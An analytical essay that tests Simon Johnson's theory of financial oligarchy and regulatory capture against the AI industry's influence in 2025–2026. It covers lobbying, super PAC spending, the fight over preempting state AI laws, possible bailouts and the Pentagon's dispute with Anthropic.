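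Johnson was more careful three months later, when Bruce Edwards interviewed him for the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*. When asked about a Big Tech oligarchy in Edwards (2025), *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap*, he said, "Perhaps not oligarchy in the traditional sense." He was referring to control over the vision for technology, and asked whether "1 or 2 or 10 people" should drive the discussion. He estimated that 95 percent of AI development spending outside China was in the United States, and said nobody knew how much China spent.

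Yet Johnson also saw "clear parallels" with finance in the early 2000s, when people deferred to the "smartest guys in the room" and bad things followed. He said Big Tech now enjoyed unparalleled "power, prestige, and access". He was comparing the deference before a crisis, and did not say that technology companies had already won a rescue or taken over their regulators. His proposals were also milder than in 2009, when he had wanted to break up the banks. He now wanted to push technology towards helping less educated workers and said that some guardrails "may also be necessary".

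### From critic to government adviser

Johnson then asked whether the AI boom itself might end badly. He examined the question in *AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025), written with Piero Novelli, who chairs the supervisory board of the stock exchange group Euronext. They drew on the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's work on manias. Some booms leave something useful behind, as the railway booms of the nineteenth century did. Johnson and Novelli counted the Dutch tulip mania and the subprime mortgage boom of the early 2000s among those that did not, and asked what the downside of the AI boom would look like. Still, they concluded that anyone who waits for the uncertainty to pass may not get the technology they need.

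Other writers have taken the comparison with 2008 further. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University report, looks ahead to a collapse of the AI boom. Ramzanali thanks Johnson and sixteen others for comments and conversations, but that doesn't make the argument Johnson's. Basis Point Insight's *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* recalls that Goldman Sachs persuaded Glenn Hubbard, then dean of Columbia Business School, to co-write a 2004 article arguing that unregulated derivatives made finance safer. According to the essay, many prominent economists of the time earned most of their income from companies, though Johnson was an exception. This brings back money as a possible reason, alongside admiration, that experts defer to an industry. *Power and Progress* had mostly pushed money into the background.

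By 2026 Johnson was speaking mostly about jobs. In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, Wong (2026) reports Johnson's view that the likely "default" is for AI to replace many people who do routine work, including early-career office workers, though he said it was too early to be sure. On MIT's podcast *Power and Consequences* (2026), he and the former regulator Gary Gensler discussed whether policy could promote both innovation and the public good. In a later episode, they asked whether AI could be steered towards creating more good jobs.

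Johnson also began working for the British government, which wants more AI. According to MIT's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025), Britain made him an AI Ambassador in November 2025 to speed up the adoption of "this brilliant technology" while spreading its benefits widely. On June 8, 2026, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) named him chair of a new joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute studies how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and whether different regions, income groups and generations share in the gains, but it does not set policy.

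The institute is an interesting case for Johnson's own theory because the UK government wants information that AI companies have about who uses their products and for what. The government published a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft in which the four companies committed to "close collaboration", and it promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. More than twenty other large companies agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. If regular contact and control of the agenda shape what officials believe, this arrangement carries some risk. But a government with its own economists and data has less need to take the companies' word. The government also plans to consult trade unions, commission outside research and draw its advisory board partly from labour market institutions. None of this shows that the companies have influenced the institute's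 findings, and one useful check will be whether the institute publishes results they dislike.

### Which steps survive the move

Johnson's argument about technology keeps the beginning of the five-step argument about finance and changes most of the rest.

| Step | Finance | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth grows | Banks' profits and pay soar | Kept: commercial success makes leaders credible |
| Wealth becomes influence | Donations, the revolving door and belief | Kept, with most weight on belief and agenda setting |
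| Influence wins favourable policy | Deregulation | Weakened: leaders can choose technology's direction themselves |
| A crisis forces a rescue | The bailouts of 2008 and 2009 | Dropped: "too big to fail" remains a form of financial power |
| The industry outlasts the crisis | The largest banks keep their power | Replaced: success reinforces the vision without any crisis |

There is a good reason to drop the rescue when applying the argument to technology companies: they have investors and lenders who can panic, but they don't have depositors in the sense that banks do. In Conversations with Tyler's *Simon Johnson on Banking, Technology, and Prosperity*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Johnson said that about $8 trillion of American bank deposits were uninsured and about $10 trillion were insured. If uninsured depositors at one bank look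 likely to lose money, those at other banks may move their money.

Without the bank rescues, the argument also loses some of its best evidence. Researchers could compare the terms of those rescues with Warren Buffett's deal or the British scheme. When technology leaders promote a vision, there are fewer records of that kind to compare. To show that their persuasion changed what happened, researchers would need to know what companies and governments would have done without it.

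### Could technology leaders choose differently?

Many businesses would reply that they have no choice. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans describes the common claim that a company has to automate to stay competitive. If that is true, replacing the people at the top would change little, because their successors would face the same rivals. Gans has himself argued that the direction of technology is a choice, but he calls the idea controversial. By his account, Acemoglu and Johnson reply that businesses made different choices in places where workers had more power.

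The book gives this reply some support. Less educated workers in Scandinavia, France and Canada did not suffer the wage losses that less educated Americans did. But Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to collective bargaining, decent minimum wages and better protection for low-paid workers. Those policies could have raised wages even if businesses in every country had bought the same machines. The comparison is therefore better evidence that societies can choose how to share the gains than that they can choose which technology to develop.

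It's also unclear that technology leaders share one vision. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that Bill Gates and Elon Musk have worried publicly about dangerous superintelligence, while others promise almost boundless prosperity. They respond that both camps believe most technology does good and that society must rely on technology to solve its problems. That isn't much to have in common, since the British officials who called AI brilliant presumably believe it too, as do many people with no stake in the industry. A narrower claim, that technology leaders prefer replacing workers to creating new tasks for them, would be easier to test because researchers could compare what the companies fund, build and sell.

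### Monopoly and control of the state

The economist Mordecai Kurz (2024) raises a similar worry in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, but his argument does not rely on persuasion. It starts from market power, the oldest form of oligarchic power in Johnson's essay. Small companies tend to sell to a dominant rival because they fear an economic war with it, and the rival acquires the technology that might have displaced it. It can then charge more and produce less. Kurz estimates that a monopoly might cut its output, and its use of labour and capital, by as much as half. When many companies have such power, investment and wages suffer across the economy.

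This explanation is easier to test than the vision oligarchy, because economists can look for market power in prices, profits and acquisitions. It also suggests that better ideas may not be enough. Acemoglu and Johnson hope that people will promote alternative visions of technology, but an inventor with one may still sell her invention to the company she hoped to challenge.

Julie Cohen, a law professor, doubts that "capture" is the right word for what technology oligarchs want. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), she argues that ordinary capture protects the ways oligarchs already make money. The bankers in Johnson's story fit that description because they wanted lighter rules and then a rescue, but left the government's basic institutions in place. Cohen argues that technology oligarchs in the United States are trying to rebuild financial and administrative institutions to control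 them more directly. She also thinks their power is, by design, largely immune to the usual tools of economic regulation.

Cohen's claim is broader than Johnson's and needs different evidence. A researcher could look for capture in finance by asking which rules the banks wanted and whether they got them. Testing Cohen's claim would also require asking who runs the agencies, who controls their data and payment systems, and whether elected officials could take that control back.

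## Does the argument fit AI companies' influence on regulation?

The bankers Johnson described were already making enormous profits when Washington deferred to them. Much of the AI industry's new wealth instead reflects what investors expect companies to earn later.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. But using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the data centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*,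 the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects on productivity so far.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that even Anthropic, which he thought was winning the AI race, had only just managed two profitable quarters in a row. Companies can pay lobbyists with investors' money as well as with profits, so the wealth step broadly fits. But this wealth could shrink quickly if investors' expectations changed.

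### Election money, careers and the race with China

In the 2026 midterm elections, people in the industry spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

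More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then grew cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

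Win rates are a poor guide to this kind of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which AI donors took as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might drop a bill even if no one had spent money against her. The November results should reduce that fear, though election filings can't show how many bills legislators decided not to write.

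Michael Kratsios is a clear case of the revolving door. He was the government's chief technology officer in President Trump's first term, then became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. But in January 2020, before he worked at Scale AI, he was promoting draft guidance against rules that would "needlessly hamper" AI innovation. He had first come to government from the investor Peter Thiel's firm, so the technology industry may have shaped his views earlier, or he may have held them before he worked in the industry.

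The industry probably benefits most from the belief that the United States must lead the world in AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration called global technological dominance "a national security imperative". OpenAI had appealed to the same belief in its advice on the plan, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in their race with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of regulation, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

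An official who holds this belief will hesitate to slow AI companies, much as officials who believed in big banks hesitated to restrain them. But China does build competitive AI, and American officials worried about Chinese technology long before ChatGPT. They can also want American AI to win without admiring the people who sell it. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that the industry's leaders are becoming "a monumental political liability", which is far from the deference that Johnson saw in 2008.

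### Two studies of capture in AI policy

In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Influence over the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, capture of academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Status, one of the mechanisms in Kwak's theory, came up in seven, as did influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts are useful as a list of possible mechanisms, but they reflect expert opinion and don't measure how often companies succeed.

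*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (November 2026), examined the control of information more directly. It tested whether industry supplies regulators with more technical material than anyone else does, which could give it an advantage. The researchers extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

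This counts against the idea that companies capture AI policy by submitting large amounts of research to public consultations. But Tran and colleagues measured what regulators received, without testing whether it changed their minds. Some earlier work they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, as the banks did after the 2008 crash, and those meetings don't show up in a count of citations in public comments.

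### The fight over state AI laws

The attempt to block state AI laws is a good test of whether the industry's influence wins favourable policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without offering a federal standard in exchange. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

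Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, then negotiated a five-year version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where a recent law protected musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

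Later that year, House leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then bypassed Congress with a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the industry still needed Congress. In July 2026 Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* described Leading the Future's side as spending to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

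By December 2026 the proposals in Congress were for stricter regulation instead. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three major ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), including a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a federal regulator for frontier AI (the most capable models) and leave stronger state laws in place. None has become law either.

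Large companies have clearly tried to turn policy in their favour, and the executive order gave them part of what they wanted. Congress has refused them the rest for a year and a half. The companies benefit from Congress's failure to pass its own rules, but lobbying is only one possible reason for that failure. Others are party disputes and real disagreement about what the rules should be.

The companies have had an easier time with voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement to "self-police" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a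 month later.

Amodei notes that the accord favours steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A company's idea thus became government policy within weeks. The company's influence over the agenda could explain this, but so could the idea's merit. More evidence will come when an auditor finds something serious, because the government will then have to decide whether to act without a law behind it.

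### Would the government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help pay for the company's computing equipment. OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, many times its annual revenue. After an outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the US had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed.

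In an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had requested a tax credit for AI data centres and suggested loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as power transformers. Many industries ask for subsidies like these, which fall well short of a rescue. Sacks's refusal is evidence against the rescue step, but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI wasn't about to collapse and it is easier to rule out a rescue before a company needs one.

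If one developer failed, the damage would probably not spread as it does among banks, because AI companies have no depositors to panic and their customers could switch to a competitor. A fall in the whole industry would be more dangerous, because the companies have begun to borrow for their data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that five of the largest technology companies are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, for the first time exceeding the cash their businesses generate. More of the money now comes through leases, private lenders and securitization, which can hide who would bear the losses. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment.

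Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point in the year after. That would be "nothing resembling a recession". But the model he used treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and a panic differs because lenders who are unsure where the losses lie may stop lending to everyone, as they did after Lehman Brothers failed.

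The government might also rescue an AI company for strategic reasons. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, citing national security, although there was no threat of a bank-style panic. An official who believes the country must lead in AI could make the same argument for a struggling developer. This would differ from the bailouts of 2008, when officials feared for the rest of the economy, but it could also lead companies to expect support.

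Nobody can yet say whether AI companies would keep their influence after a crisis, because no comparable crisis has tested it.

### Coercion, rivalry and angry voters

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies have captured the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

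Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to reconsider.

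The case suggests Anthropic has less structural power than HSBC had when it refused state capital in 2008. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because other companies sell capable models. But a government can treat one company harshly and still serve the rest of its industry, so the case is better evidence against a single developer's power than against AI companies' collective influence.

AI companies also disagree with one another. In the Bores race, people from OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides. Even one executive's positions can seem to conflict. On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Altman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, while Brockman remained among the largest donors to a network that supports light regulation. He might sincerely want a few strict federal limits and little other regulation, but his donations to the network promote the second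 part.

Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and anger over them helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win when voters aren't paying attention. If he is right, AI companies will struggle to get favours through a public vote and will do better in processes few people follow, such as the drafting of the accord's technical standards.

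### Two opposite charges

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture in two ways that seem contradictory. Some say the companies block rules to avoid the cost of obeying them, while others say the companies help write rules to shut out smaller competitors.

The companies respond to the charge of blocking regulation by arguing that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive, especially for start-ups, and that a single national standard would serve everyone better. Citibank's regulator could have made much the same argument about credit card fees. The argument is a reasonable one for replacing state laws with a federal law, but it does little to defend the ban on state rules that the House passed in 2025, which included no federal standard to replace them.

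Sacks made the opposite charge after Amodei proposed federal legislation in November 2026. The proposal included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. It would also let officials block dangerous training or releases. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big company can absorb and a small one can't. He also argued that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

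*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to let people sue over harm from AI products. The law professor Gregory Dickinson defends a similar approach in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that rules written for one technology concentrate benefits on its largest companies and spread the burden thinly over everyone else, so those companies have the most reason to shape the rules. General laws on fraud and negligence are harder to tailor to one industry.

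Sacks's charge against Amodei is plausible, since Anthropic would be among the leaders if AI development slowed. Sacks has interests too, since he co-founded a venture capital firm that backs start-ups. Someone can accept his charge and still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but not to let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

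Lawmakers can also answer much of the fixed-cost objection by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, particularly when users can download and modify them. Any exemption that makes a law fairer to start-ups may therefore leave out some models that worry these advocates.

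Amodei responds to the suggestion that companies should slow down voluntarily by arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks. Because the delay involved some sacrifice, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though a company that expects the law to bind its rivals soon could also accept a short delay.

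How companies respond to changes in a bill would help distinguish these motives. Suppose Congress offered a strict national standard, exempted small developers whose models passed a basic danger test, and paid for audits of companies trying to enter the frontier market. A company that mainly wanted to avoid rules would still oppose the bill. One that wanted to keep rivals out would support the strict standard but fight the exemption and the audit money. It would probably do this in private, so researchers would need its lobbying records and suggested amendments as well as its public statements. A company that mainly feared unsafe AI would have little reason to object to the exemption or the audit money. If the bill passed, economists could check whether new developers kept entering the frontier market or stayed just small enough to qualify for the exemption.
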